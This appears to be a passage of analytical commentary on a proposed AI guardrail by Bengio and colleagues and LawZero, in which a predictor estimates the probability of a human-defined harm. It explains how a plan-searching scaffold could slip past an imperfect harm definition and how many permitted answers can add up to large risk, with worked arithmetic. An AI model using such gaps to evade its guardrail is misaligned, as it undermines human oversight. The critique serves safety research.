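People, not the predictor, must define harm by writing a description of H in ordinary language. The predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a given moral principle, but LawZero says it does not care about the principle. If the description of H is ambiguous, the predictor can spread its probability over several readings, so a reading under which the action is harmful raises the estimate of harm.

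The choice of H is partly political. A public health agency might name mass poisoning as the harm. A government that named "loss of public confidence" could use the same code to suppress an accurate forecast of a bank failure. Auditors can see the choice in the code, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network, but someone still has to decide who the auditors are and what they may change.

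Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and no training process optimises against it. This is a good reply for a system that answers questions one at a time, but it is less convincing for a scaffold that searches thousands of plans for the best one the guardrail will allow. If the definition covers bank runs but not frozen accounts, that search will tend to find plans that freeze accounts.

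### Small risks that add up

The guardrail checks one release at a time, so a series of permitted answers could add up to a serious risk. Suppose α is 0.7 and each of ten answers raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.69. The guardrail permits all ten, but if their effects add, the log-odds rise by 6.9. That multiplies the odds by about 1,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into about one in a thousand.

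Including earlier answers in the context helps the predictor detect that a tenth answer would complete a recipe. But the guardrail still compares the risk of releasing the tenth answer with the risk of withholding it, and the first nine answers have already raised both.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for single answers does not keep the whole deployment below A_safe, their limit on its total risk. Designers must check or assume that the limit holds even for a perfect predictor. One proposal is to divide the limit among the answers. With a limit of 0.7 and 1,000 answers, each answer may raise the log-odds by 0.0007. If the risk is 1 per cent when the system stays silent, the guardrail must distinguish 1 per cent from 1.0007 per cent. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out in the subtraction, but the remaining error would have to be smaller than that gap. Allowing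 a larger increase per answer would require less precision, but it would mean either fewer answers or more total risk.
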